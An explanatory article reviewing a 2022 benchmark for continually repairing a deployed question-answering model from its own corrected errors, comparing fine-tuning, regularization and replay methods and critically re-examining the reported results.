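# Robin Jia on continual model refinement in out-of-distribution data streams

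## The problem and the benchmark: repairing a model from its own errors

Continual model refinement (CMR) is the problem of updating a deployed language model, step by step, from its own corrected errors while keeping its earlier abilities. The standard example is a question-answering service. Engineers train a model once on a large set of questions with known answers, then put it online for people to use. Some of the questions people ask resemble the training set, but many don't, and the model makes many more mistakes on those.

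Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different source or population than a model's training data. Quiz clues and news stories, for example, are OOD for a model trained on questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. The natural way to repair the model's mistakes on such data is to collect them, add the right answers and train the model on the corrected examples. But training on new examples tends to make a neural network quickly and drastically lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

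Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that training on new data moves a network's parameters towards the best values for that data, and so probably away from the best values for the old data. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that even a small amount of new training disrupts performance on earlier tasks, contrary to some researchers' guess in the 1980s that the effects of many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn old and new material together if the two alternate during training, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

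Continual learning is the study of how to learn incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. Training on everything seen so far is always possible, but it requires more and more memory and computing. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch every so often, despite the cost. They also list correcting errors in a trained model as an important potential use of continual learning, and CMR is a precise version of that use.

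Lin, Wang and colleagues named the problem and built a benchmark for it in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, presented at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Three of the authors, Bill Yuchen Lin, Robin Jia and Xiang Ren, were at the University of Southern California (USC). The other four, Sida Wang, Xi Victoria Lin, Lin Xiao and Wen-tau Yih, were at Facebook AI Research, where Bill Yuchen Lin did the work as an intern. Jia, an assistant professor at USC, studies how to make language systems reliable and had earlier spent a year as a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research. He is the fourth of the seven authors, so the paper's claims should be credited to the whole group.

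A later survey, *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024), uses "model refinement" more loosely, for any method that corrects a model's errors, preserves its performance on other inputs and needs only moderate computing. In CMR, new errors keep appearing, and each repair must still work after all the later ones.

### One step of refinement

Let $D$ be the upstream data, a set of questions $x$ with correct answers $y$ from an upstream distribution $\mathcal{U}$. Engineers take a general pretrained language model and train it further on $D$. The result is the upstream model, $f_0$. After deployment, questions arrive in batches $Q_1, \dots, Q_T$, which together form the query stream. At each step $t$ the following happens:

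1. The current model, $f_{t-1}$, answers every question in $Q_t$.
2. Annotators supply the correct answers to the questions it got wrong. These make up the error set $E_t = \{(x, y) \in Q_t : f_{t-1}(x) \neq y\}$, and the sequence of error sets is the error stream.
3. A refinement method $g$ takes $f_{t-1}$ and $E_t$ and produces a new model, $f_t = g(f_{t-1}, E_t)$.
4. The new model $f_t$ goes into service and answers $Q_{t+1}$.

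Lin and colleagues want $f_t$ to correct the errors in $E_t$ immediately, still answer the earlier questions it used to get right, and do well on future questions.

Two consequences of this set-up are easy to miss. The error stream depends on the method: two methods that start from the same $f_0$ and receive the same queries will soon make different mistakes, and so will train on different data. And the new training signal in each batch consists entirely of failures. If the model answers an unfamiliar question correctly, nobody labels that question, and nothing in $E_t$ protects the correct answer from the next update. (Some methods keep a store of older examples for this reason.)

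The loop depends on somebody noticing each error and labeling it correctly. Lin and colleagues justify the focus on errors by cost, since a service receives far too many questions to annotate them all, and the common practice is to annotate the ones that people report as wrong. That description of practice seems right, but the benchmark finds errors by comparing the model's answers with an answer key, so it catches every error immediately and with no false alarms. Real users let wrong answers pass and sometimes complain about right ones, and corrections take time. Results on the benchmark therefore measure repair under ideal conditions, where every error is corrected promptly and accurately.

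### Separate tasks and continuous streams

Most earlier work on continual learning used a different kind of stream. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), the field started with streams in which concepts never overlap and come one after another, because forgetting is most severe when new concepts suddenly replace old ones. One popular setup splits a dataset of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network trains on one task at a time, often with a marked boundary between tasks. Many methods use this boundary to decide when to update the memory buffer or save a copy of the model, for example.

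A deployed question-answering model gets no such signal. Its task is always to answer questions, but the mix of questions drifts, and old kinds of question come back. Van de Ven and colleagues call learning "domain-incremental" when the structure of the problem stays the same but the distribution of inputs shifts, and "task-free" when the shifts are gradual and earlier material can return. CMR is domain-incremental and largely task-free, though its main source of questions can change abruptly between batches. It also adds an error stream, which Lin and colleagues say conventional formulations lack.

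### Where the questions come from

The benchmark uses extractive question answering, in which a system receives a question and a passage and must find the word or phrase in the passage that answers it. The data come from a 2019 competition, the shared task of the workshop on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 existing datasets to one format, let ten teams train systems on six of them, and tested the systems on the other twelve to measure whether they could handle questions unlike those in their training set. Jia was the third of the paper's six authors and is listed in the workshop proceedings as one of the organisers.

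Lin and colleagues used one of the six training datasets, SQuAD, as the upstream data and the other five as the OOD sources. SQuAD is a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The table gives each dataset's origin and average passage length from Fisch and colleagues, and the number of questions in its development set, from which Lin and colleagues built their streams.

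| Dataset | Role | Questions | Passages | Average passage length (tokens) | Development questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Upstream | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 137 | 10,507 |
| Natural Questions | OOD | Google searches by real users | Wikipedia | 153 | 12,836 |
| HotpotQA | OOD | Crowdworkers, combining two paragraphs | Wikipedia | 232 | 5,904 |
| SearchQA | OOD | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web snippets | 749 | 16,980 |
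| TriviaQA | OOD | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Web search results | 784 | 7,785 |
| NewsQA | OOD (inferred) | Crowdworkers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN articles | 599 | 4,212 |

NewsQA is marked "inferred" because of a slip in the paper. Lin and colleagues write that they use "the other five parts" of MRQA as OOD data, but they name only four: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA. They cite Trischler and colleagues (2017) for TriviaQA, but that is the NewsQA paper; TriviaQA is the work of Joshi and colleagues. The training release of MRQA (2019) contains six datasets, and NewsQA is the only one missing from the paper's list. Most likely, a few words dropped out between "TriviaQA" and the citation. The data page of the CMR project site has instructions for downloading the MRQA files into folders, one per source, but it does not name the sources, so NewsQA remains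 a strong inference.

Lin and colleagues chose SQuAD as the upstream set because developers often use it for deployed models, and because real users' questions may look more like those in Natural Questions and SearchQA. The second reason holds well for Natural Questions, whose questions people typed into Google, but less well for SearchQA, since few people phrase their questions as *Jeopardy!* clues. The choice may not matter much, because the team saw a similar trend when they used Natural Questions as the upstream set.

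The definition $f_{t-1}(x) \neq y$ counts a nearly right answer as an error, and near misses are common in this kind of task. MRQA's own baseline, a medium-sized BERT model trained on all six datasets, matched the reference answer exactly on 50.8% of NewsQA questions but scored 66.8 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. So some of the "errors" in a CMR stream are probably answers with a word too many or too few. TriviaQA and SearchQA also pair questions with passages found automatically by searching for text that contains the answer. A passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer, and correcting an error on it then teaches the model very little about reading.

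### Building a stream

Lin and colleagues wanted streams that change unpredictably, mix several sources at every step, and contain fewer and fewer familiar questions as time goes on. Their algorithm starts from a set $V_0$ of upstream questions that the model did not train on (the development part of SQuAD) and the OOD sources $V_1, \dots, V_N$. Three numbers control the stream:

- $\alpha$ sets how fast the upstream questions disappear. At step $t$ they make up a share $\alpha^{t-1}$ of the batch.
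- $\beta$ is the probability that the main OOD source stays the same from one step to the next. The paper calls it a "transition probability", which invites the opposite reading, but the algorithm is explicit that the source switches with probability $1 - \beta$.
- $\gamma$ is the share of the OOD questions that comes from the main source. The rest come from the other OOD sources, pooled together.

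The standard setting is $T = 100$ batches of $b = 64$ questions, with $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. At step 10, the number of upstream questions is $64 \times 0.9^9 = 24.8$, which rounds to 25 and leaves 39 OOD questions. The main source supplies $39 \times 0.8 = 31.2$ of them, or 31 after rounding, and the other sources supply the remaining 8. If the main source is SearchQA, those 31 questions are *Jeopardy!* clues, and SearchQA has an even chance of remaining the main source at step 11.

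The first batch contains only upstream questions, since $\alpha^0 = 1$. From step 48 onwards, the upstream share rounds to zero, and each batch holds 51 questions from the main source and 13 from the others. The model therefore receives nothing that resembles its original training data for more than half of the stream.

By contrast, each OOD source is likely to take the lead repeatedly. With $\beta = 0.5$, a source leads for two steps on average, so the lead changes about fifty times in a hundred steps. Even when a source isn't leading, it contributes a few questions to most batches. This may make forgetting easier to avoid in one respect than in conventional continual learning, because the model keeps getting fresh practice on errors from old sources. Lin and colleagues describe their setting as more challenging, and it is certainly less predictable. The upstream questions fade out and never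 come back, so upstream knowledge is the most exposed to forgetting.

The idea of a randomly switching source comes from OSAKA, a set-up that Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues proposed in *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (2020). As in CMR, the model is pretrained, then enters a stream with hidden boundaries where old tasks return. A Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, picks the task at each step. The chance of staying with the same task (OSAKA's $\alpha$) plays the role of $\beta$ in CMR. Caccia and colleagues set it to 0.98 or 0.90, so their tasks last far longer than CMR's typical two steps. They point out that returning tasks give the model a form of "implicit replay", the same effect that may soften forgetting in CMR.

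Lin and colleagues changed OSAKA's setup so that each batch mixes sources instead of coming from a single task, upstream questions become rarer over time instead of recurring at a steady rate, and the model learns only from its mistakes instead of from everything it sees. OSAKA's experiments cover only image classification, with datasets ranging from handwritten digits to a version of ImageNet. OSAKA is more general in one respect, because the correct answer to the same input can change with the context. A picture of a letter may call for the name of the letter at one step and the name of the font at another. CMR has no counterpart to this feature, which would be needed to model facts that go out of date.

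### The five scores

$\mathrm{Acc}(f, S)$ is the share of questions in a set $S$ that model $f$ answers correctly. Lin and colleagues score a method in five ways at each step.

The error-fixing rate is the share of the newest errors that the updated model now gets right:

$$\mathrm{EFR}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, E_t)$$

Upstream knowledge retention is accuracy on the original training data, and online knowledge retention is accuracy on all the questions from earlier batches:

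$$\mathrm{UKR}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, D), \qquad \mathrm{OKR}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, Q_{<t}), \qquad Q_{<t} = Q_1 \cup \dots \cup Q_{t-1}$$

Lin and colleagues estimate both measures from samples to reduce computation. The model has already trained on the corrected answers to some questions in the earlier batches, so a high OKR partly reflects memory of those corrections.

The cumulative success rate is the share of past questions that the model got right on arrival, before any correction:

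$$\mathrm{CSR}(t) = 1 - \frac{|E_{<t}|}{|Q_{<t}|}$$

Here $E_{<t}$ is the set of errors from all earlier steps. This score is the closest to what users experience. It changes slowly because early errors still count at the end.

Knowledge generalization is accuracy on a set $H$ of held-out questions from the same sources as the stream:

$$\mathrm{KG}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, H)$$

The questions in $H$ are new but their sources are not, which limits what the score can show about robustness.

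An overall score averages the last four:

$$\mathrm{OEC} = \frac{\mathrm{UKR} + \mathrm{OKR} + \mathrm{CSR} + \mathrm{KG}}{4}$$

The average across scores excludes the error-fixing rate because each method is tested on its own set of errors, while the other scores use the same questions for every method. Lin and colleagues report each score both at the final step and averaged over all steps.

At the end of the standard stream, the frozen upstream model scored 80.27% on upstream retention, 36.13% on online retention, 35.44% on cumulative success and 31.25% on generalization, for an overall score of 45.77. The drop from 80% to 31% measures how different the new sources are from the upstream data. The model gets about 41 of the 64 questions in a batch wrong, so labelling only the errors still means labelling most of the traffic, at least until repairs reduce the error rate. Online retention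 and cumulative success are the same quantity by definition when a model never changes, so the 0.7-point gap between them comes from sampling, and differences of that size between two methods deserve little weight.

Upstream retention counts for a quarter of the overall score until the end of the stream, long after the last upstream question has arrived. This weighting reflects a judgement about forgetting that not everyone in the field shares. Caccia and colleagues measure only cumulative accuracy in OSAKA, and argue that a model should be free to partly forget a rare task if that makes room for common ones. They would be right, and CSR alone would be enough, if the stream fully represented future demand, but people who run deployed systems can rarely be sure that it does. Caccia and colleagues themselves give the example of a diagnostic system that learns about a new group of patients and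 loses its ability to diagnose an earlier one. Its operators would want to know about the loss even in a month when no patient from the earlier group turns up, and separate retention scores would show it.

Lin and colleagues generated 32 validation streams and 8 test streams with the same settings. They used the validation streams to choose each method's learning rate and other adjustable settings, then ran the method five times on each test stream, for 40 runs per method. Both groups of streams draw on the same sources and must reuse many questions, because the 40 streams need roughly 230,000 OOD questions and the five development sets hold only 47,717. The paper doesn't describe any step to keep the tuning questions separate from the test questions. This probably makes every method look a little better than it would in real use, where an operator would have to choose the settings before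 seeing any of the new sources. It should affect the ranking of the methods less, since they all had the same advantage.

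## How the model is updated, and how much it forgets

Lin and colleagues compared six ways of updating the model after each batch of errors, plus one combination. All start from the same upstream model, BART-base, a pretrained language model with about 140 million parameters, which the team trained on SQuAD for 30 passes through the data. They also tried BART-large, but it ran about five times slower and showed the same main patterns in preliminary results, so they kept the smaller model for the full comparison.

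### Fine-tuning, with and without a penalty

Continual fine-tuning is the simplest method. At each step it trains the current model on the newest errors, $E_t$, which contain only about 30 questions, for 20 passes at a small learning rate. It stores nothing but the model.

Regularization adds a term, $R_t$, that makes changes to the model costly:

$$\text{total loss at step } t = \text{loss on } E_t + \lambda R_t$$

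The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\Delta_t^i$ be the change in parameter $i$ since the previous step. The L2 penalty adds up the squared changes in all the parameters:

$$R_t = \sum_i \left(\Delta_t^i\right)^2$$

This requires one extra copy of the model, and it treats all parameters alike. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argued against this equal treatment. They trained a network on several scrambled versions of the same handwritten digits, one after another. An equal penalty preserved much of the network's skill on the first version but left it unable to learn the second properly.

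Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), works like a set of springs that hold parameters near their old values, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter most. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

where $\theta^*_A$ is the set of parameters at the end of task A. The weight $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and estimates how sharply the loss on task A curves upwards as parameter $i$ moves away from its old value. If one parameter has a weight of 100 and another has a weight of 1, moving the first by 0.01 costs as much as moving the second by 0.1.

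CMR has no separate tasks, so Lin and colleagues used an online version, in which $F_i^{(j)}$ is the weight of parameter $i$ computed at step $j$:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left(\Delta_t^i\right)^2 \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} F_i^{(j)}$$

The method only has to store a running sum of the weights from each step, which is one number per parameter. It takes more computation than the L2 penalty because it also has to calculate those weights.

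This version probably protects upstream knowledge rather weakly. It measures each change from the latest model, whereas the original measures from the model that had just learned the old task. A hundred steps with small penalties can therefore move the parameters far from $f_0$, and the L2 penalty has the same weakness. The sum also begins with the first online step and has no term for the upstream data. Even if the code includes such a term, the team set what seems to be a decay factor to 0.9, which would shrink the term below 1% of its original weight within 50 steps. *Progress & Compress* (2018), which added a forgetting mechanism of this kind to online EWC, assumed known task boundaries, which a CMR system doesn't have.

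These results may also understate how well EWC can perform. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) compares several common ways of computing the weights and concludes that switching to a different one could probably improve many published EWC scores.

### Replaying old examples

Experience replay stores earlier examples in memory and, every $k$ steps, mixes a random sample $R_t$ of them into training. Lin and colleagues replayed 32 examples at a time, with $k=1$ or $k=3$.

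One of their two changes to the standard method was to split the memory. The upstream memory holds the whole SQuAD training set, while the online memory starts empty and gains the corrected errors from each batch, ending with a little under 3,000 questions. SQuAD is so much larger that random draws from a single memory would contain hardly any online errors.

The other change was to train on the replayed examples $R_t$ and the new errors $E_t$ together. The standard method trains on $R_t$ first and then on $E_t$, so the last updates come from the errors. The team report that both changes improved results, but give no figures for either.

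Replay keeps all this text in storage, which may not always be necessary. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a very small model, trained on four simple tasks in turn, avoided forgetting by replaying examples it had generated itself.

Random replay also spends training time on examples that the model is in no danger of forgetting. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, proposed choosing the examples that the coming update would damage most. The CMR version of their method, maximally interfered replay (MIR), works as follows:

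1. Draw a random pool of $c$ candidates from memory.
2. Train a temporary copy of $f_{t-1}$ on the new errors. The result is the virtual model, $\hat{f}_t$.
3. Score each candidate by how much its loss rises between $f_{t-1}$ and $\hat{f}_t$.
4. Discard the virtual model, and train $f_{t-1}$ on the new errors together with the highest-scoring candidates.

The score for a question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$ is

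$$\text{score}_{\text{MIR}}(x_i, y_i) = \text{loss}(\hat{f}_t(x_i), y_i) - \text{loss}(f_{t-1}(x_i), y_i)$$

Lin and colleagues also tried a variant of their own, MaxLoss, which drops the second term and ranks candidates by their loss after the virtual update:

$$\text{score}_{\text{MaxLoss}}(x_i, y_i) = \text{loss}(\hat{f}_t(x_i), y_i)$$

Suppose the virtual update raises the loss on example A from 0.2 to 1.4, and on example B from 2.0 to 2.5. A's loss rises by 1.2 and B's by 0.5, so MIR replays A. MaxLoss replays B, because B has the higher loss after the update.

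The better choice depends on why B's loss was already high. If the model once answered B correctly but gradually forgot it over earlier updates, MIR will keep ranking it too low. If B has a bad answer key, or a passage that doesn't support the answer, MaxLoss will keep wasting space on it. Aljundi and colleagues also tested a score that accounts for gradual forgetting by measuring the rise from the lowest loss recorded for each example. If B's loss had once been 0.1, its score would be 2.4, and B would rank above A. Lin and colleagues' paper doesn't include this version.

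MIR and MaxLoss take more computation than random replay. The virtual update is a single training step in the original MIR, but in CMR it lasts as long as an ordinary round of fine-tuning. By a rough count, random replay at every step processes about twice as many training examples as continual fine-tuning. MIR and MaxLoss each process about three times as many as continual fine-tuning, and they also have to score the pool. Lin and colleagues call replay "slightly more expensive", which seems to understate the difference for MIR and MaxLoss.

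### How much each method forgets

The comparison uses the standard streams, with 40 runs per method. The overall score in the table is the average of four scores, two for retention and two for new questions. "Errors fixed" is an average over all steps.

| Method | Errors fixed | Upstream retention, final | Online retention, final | Overall, final | Overall, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
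| Frozen upstream model | 0.00 | 80.27 | 36.13 | 45.77 | 50.04 |
| Continual fine-tuning | 97.36 | 66.21 | 77.73 | 61.58 | 64.38 |
| L2 penalty | 97.18 | 71.09 | 83.59 | 65.09 | 65.81 |
| EWC | 97.49 | 68.55 | 85.74 | 65.31 | 65.75 |
| Random replay, every third step | 97.07 | 72.46 | 87.30 | 66.63 | 66.55 |
| Random replay, every step | 96.72 | 78.13 | 86.52 | 68.18 | 68.31 |
| MIR, every third step, pool of 256 | 97.08 | 75.78 | 87.50 | 67.40 | 66.79 |
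| MIR, every step, pool of 256 | 96.59 | 79.49 | 90.43 | 69.27 | 68.31 |
| MIR, every step, pool of 512 | 96.96 | 79.69 | 89.45 | 68.68 | 67.95 |
| MIR, every step, pool of 1,024 | 96.71 | 78.13 | 87.89 | 68.11 | 67.54 |
| MaxLoss, every third step, pool of 256 | 97.43 | 75.00 | 84.77 | 66.55 | 66.54 |
| MaxLoss, every step, pool of 256 | 96.54 | 77.54 | 89.26 | 68.30 | 68.11 |
| MaxLoss, every step, pool of 512 | 97.41 | 77.54 | 89.65 | 68.97 | 66.48 |
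| MaxLoss, every step, pool of 1,024 | 96.63 | 80.66 | 91.02 | 69.59 | 68.17 |
| MIR (every step, pool of 256) with L2 penalty | 96.15 | 79.49 | 90.04 | 69.91 | 69.30 |

Every method immediately fixes more than 95% of errors. The test uses the same questions that the model has just trained on 20 times, so this result mostly shows that the training worked. It also shows that protecting old knowledge hardly interferes with fixing errors right away.

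Continual fine-tuning forgets a lot, losing 14 points of upstream accuracy over the stream. Its online retention is far above the frozen model's because it has learned from thousands of corrections. But that retention averages 83.87% over the stream and finishes at 77.73%, and Lin and colleagues saw no sign of the decline levelling off. Nearly all of the 22% of past questions it gets wrong at the end are ones it once got right, either on arrival or just after a correction.

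The penalties help more with online questions than with upstream ones. EWC improves online retention by 8 points over continual fine-tuning but upstream retention by only 2.3, as one would expect if its penalty protects recent repairs rather than the original training. The simple L2 penalty does slightly better than EWC on upstream questions and slightly worse on online ones. EWC's clear advantage in the handwritten-digit experiments doesn't reappear here.

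Replay is the only approach that keeps upstream accuracy near its starting level. With replay at every step, all the variants finish within three points of the frozen model on upstream questions and retain 86% to 91% of online ones. Little of the gain can come from replaying the test questions themselves. The upstream test and replay both draw on the SQuAD training set, but 100 steps of 32 examples can cover only a small part of it.

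The final retention scores don't look like averages of 40 runs, however. All 28 scores for the updated models match a whole number of correct answers out of 512. For example, 66.21% is 339 out of 512, and 91.02% is 466. An average over 40 runs would match a whole number only about one time in twenty, so 28 matches can't be a coincidence. Most likely, each final score comes from a single run tested on 512 questions. If so, sampling gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for a score near 80%, not counting variation between streams or seeds. The project's *Evaluation Protocol & Analysis* page describes repeated test runs, but neither it nor the paper reports how much the results varied.

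The 12-point gap in upstream retention between continual fine-tuning and random replay at every step is easily large enough to be reliable despite this problem, but many smaller differences are not. For instance, Lin and colleagues point out that MaxLoss finishes slightly above the frozen model on upstream questions, but the difference is two questions out of 512.

### How often to replay, and what to choose

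Replaying at every step instead of every third step raises final upstream retention by 5.7 points for random replay, 3.7 for MIR and 2.5 for MaxLoss. Lin and colleagues note that it also raises final online retention for MIR and MaxLoss but lowers it slightly for random replay, and they conclude that choosing examples by their loss finds more important ones. The averages over the stream don't support this conclusion. With more frequent replay, random replay's average online retention rises from 87.29% to 89.38%, and its average overall score is 68.31, equal to MIR's and slightly above MaxLoss's.

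So frequent replay clearly helps, while the benefit of careful selection is uncertain. MIR had looked stronger on images. With 100 stored images per class from a standard photo dataset, Aljundi and colleagues measured 47.6% accuracy (±1.1 points) for MIR and 41.3% (±1.9) for random replay over 15 runs. But Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, found MIR only marginally better than random replay when correcting errors in other language models. Random replay at every step seems the sensible default for a CMR system, since random selection also takes the least computation. It still needs testing in each new setting, because *When to Review* (2026) reports a case of continued pretraining in which a model scored 8.4% on a reasoning benchmark with uniform replay and 44.3% without replay.

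Lin and colleagues also claim that MaxLoss is a more stable way to rank examples than MIR. As evidence, they report that when the candidate pool grows from 256 to 1,024, MaxLoss's final retention rises by 3.1 points on upstream questions and 1.8 on online ones, while MIR's falls by 1.4 and 2.5. These changes range from 7 to 16 questions out of 512, which is too few to establish a trend.

The time averages suggest the reverse. As the pool grows, MaxLoss's average upstream retention falls from 78.16% to 75.57% at a pool size of 512, then rises to 77.61%, while MIR's stays between 77.47% and 77.86%. The dip is suspicious because all the time averages in that row lie within 0.4 points of those for MaxLoss with replay every third step. The table may include a run with the wrong replay interval. Either way, the claim about stability isn't established. Favouring high-loss examples may still be sound.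 In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) got better results from storing such examples than from storing randomly chosen ones, though they note that two earlier studies found the opposite.

The team say their pool-size result for MIR conflicts with the original MIR experiments, perhaps because their streams are more complex. But the original experiments varied the memory size instead. Aljundi and colleagues got larger gains from storing more images per class, which adds variety, and kept the candidate pool at 50, a size they had picked over 100 and 150 on validation data. Aljundi and colleagues drew the pool at random partly to keep the replayed examples diverse. A larger pool makes the selection more extreme, and some of that diversity is lost when all 32 places go to the top 3% of candidates. This might explain MIR's decline, if the decline is real.

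### Combining methods and changing the stream

Lin and colleagues compared the answers that different refined models gave to the same questions. Models refined with continual fine-tuning and the two penalties gave similar answers, while those refined with replay gave quite different ones, and the differences grew as the stream went on. The team took this as a sign that replay and regularization have separate benefits. Different answers alone don't prove that, so they tested it by adding the L2 penalty to MIR.

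The combination has the best overall score of any method that learns during the stream, both at the end (69.91) and averaged over time (69.30). It leads MaxLoss with the largest pool by only 0.3 points at the end, but by a full point on the time average. It retains no more at the end than MIR alone, so the final improvement comes entirely from new questions. The result is promising but comes from a single pairing.

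The team also ran five of the methods on streams with different dynamics, keeping the settings they had tuned on the standard stream. The table gives each method's final overall gain over the frozen model. $\beta$ is the chance that the main source stays the same, and $\gamma$ is that source's share of the OOD questions; their standard values are 0.5 and 0.8. In the standard row, the replay scores match those for replay every third step with a pool of 256, so the other rows probably use the same settings.

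| Stream | Continual fine-tuning | EWC | Random replay | MIR | MaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.81 | 19.54 | 20.86 | 21.63 | 20.78 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 23.40 | 24.14 | 26.32 | 26.04 | 26.05 |
| $\beta=0.9$ | 18.61 | 19.38 | 20.78 | 20.60 | 19.51 |
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 19.97 | 20.10 | 21.97 | 22.04 | 23.01 |
| $\gamma=0.2$ | 17.37 | 16.22 | 19.15 | 19.45 | 20.60 |

Replay beats both continual fine-tuning and EWC on every stream. The best kind of replay depends on the stream. MIR does best on the standard stream, random replay when $\beta$ changes, and MaxLoss when $\gamma$ changes, but the three are never more than 1.5 points apart.

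The advantage over continual fine-tuning is much smaller on the other four streams than on the standard one. Random replay's lead drops from 5 points to between 1.8 and 2.9. EWC leads by 3.7 points on the standard stream and by less than a point on the next three, and at $\gamma=0.2$ it is 1.2 points behind. Perhaps the tuned settings don't transfer, or perhaps continual fine-tuning had an unlucky run on the standard stream, where its gain is the lowest of the five streams.

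In the stream with $\gamma=0.2$, the main source also supplies only a fifth of the questions, which is no more than the average for the five OOD sources. The mix therefore hardly changes from step to step once the upstream questions have gone. Because the model then regularly trains on every source, a penalty on change may slow its learning more than it prevents forgetting.

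## Whether repairs carry over to new inputs

A model could remember corrected answers without doing any better on new questions. Two of the benchmark's scores, knowledge generalization (held-out accuracy) and cumulative success, use questions that the model hasn't yet trained on. The table gives both scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Held-out accuracy, final | Held-out accuracy, average over time | Cumulative success, final |
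|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen upstream model | 31.25 | 31.25 | 35.44 |
| Continual fine-tuning | 48.91 | 45.68 | 53.48 |
| L2 penalty | 51.17 | 47.12 | 54.50 |
| EWC | 53.28 | 47.34 | 53.67 |
| Random replay, every third step | 52.66 | 47.61 | 54.08 |
| Random replay, every step | 52.73 | 47.17 | 55.33 |
| MaxLoss, every step, pool of 512 | 52.81 | 46.45 | 55.88 |
| MIR, every step, pool of 256 | 51.25 | 47.28 | 55.91 |
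| MIR (every step, pool of 256) with L2 penalty | 52.66 | 47.90 | 57.45 |
| Offline training on all errors | 56.17 | – | 93.81 |

Repairs carry over to new questions of this kind. The frozen model answers less than a third of the held-out questions correctly, while every refined model answers about half correctly.

Most of the gain comes from plain continual fine-tuning. It raises final held-out accuracy by 17.7 points, and EWC, the best of the methods that learn during the stream, adds another 4.4. On cumulative success, fine-tuning gains 18.0 points, and MIR combined with the L2 penalty adds another 4.0. Continual fine-tuning's final held-out accuracy is also above its average, while its final retention scores are below their averages. So the model keeps getting better at the new sources while losing answers it once had.

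Lin and colleagues suggest that replay might hurt generalization to held-out questions, while regularization might preserve it in the long run, because EWC has the best final held-out accuracy despite a lower cumulative success rate than the replay methods. These results are not good evidence that replay hurts generalization. EWC's final accuracy is 53.28%, about half a point above the best replay variant's 52.81%. All sixteen final held-out scores in the paper match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,280, so they too probably come from single runs. If so, the gap is six questions, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. When held-out accuracy is averaged over time, random replay every third step is slightly ahead of EWC.

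The combination has a more substantial lead in cumulative success, 1.5 points over MIR alone on a stream of 6,400 questions. Lin and colleagues call this lead significant but don't report a statistical test.

### The offline reference model

To show what might be achievable, Lin and colleagues also trained a model offline. They collected all the errors the frozen model makes on the stream, added a subset of SQuAD, and trained the upstream model on the combined data. The resulting model scores 56.17% on held-out questions, 2.9 points above EWC. Part of its lead may come from having more corrections to learn from, since the frozen model makes about 4,130 errors over the stream, compared with about 2,980 for continual fine-tuning.

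The offline model's cumulative success rate of 93.81% isn't comparable with the other methods' rates, which count answers given before any correction. The offline model doesn't exist until the stream is over, so its rate must be its accuracy on questions whose corrections it has already been trained on. The paper doesn't state this, but the set-up implies it, and the model's online retention is almost identical at 93.75%.

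This inflates the offline model's overall score of 81.88, which makes the best CMR method seem to have 12 points of room to improve. Without cumulative success, the other three scores average 77.9 for the offline model and 74.1 for MIR with the L2 penalty, a gap of less than 4 points.

### New questions and new sources

Lin and colleagues describe the held-out test as measuring generalization to unseen OOD data, but its questions come from the same sources as the stream. The score therefore measures how well the model has adapted to those sources, not how it would handle a new one. The twelve MRQA datasets not used in the streams would be a natural way to test performance on new sources, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

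The closest evidence comes from a study of the same six MRQA datasets, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020). They trained one BERT model on SQuAD alone and five more on SQuAD plus 2,000 questions from one other dataset each, then tested every model on every dataset. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with a range for the four models whose extra questions came from a dataset other than the test dataset.

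| Test dataset | SQuAD only | Plus 2,000 questions from the same dataset | Plus 2,000 questions from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.43 | 50.50 | 49.35 to 56.58 |
| HotpotQA | 44.88 | 53.60 | 42.88 to 44.38 |
| NewsQA | 40.45 | 44.00 | 39.15 to 40.90 |
| Natural Questions | 42.78 | 54.85 | 47.05 to 48.18 |
| SearchQA | 17.98 | 59.80 | 20.40 to 25.95 |

The extra questions raise accuracy by an average of 13.6 points on their own dataset and 2.5 points on the other new datasets. Extra questions from any other dataset make results on HotpotQA slightly worse and barely change those on NewsQA. Unusually, TriviaQA gains more from 2,000 SearchQA questions than from 2,000 of its own. Both datasets use passages from the web, so similarity between sources probably matters a lot.

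In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, the extra questions were a random sample, and the model trained on them alongside SQuAD. In CMR, a model that has already been trained is updated on its errors. If CMR repairs still transfer in a similar way, a model that gains 20 points on the sources in its stream might gain only a few on a new source.

### What a model learns from its errors

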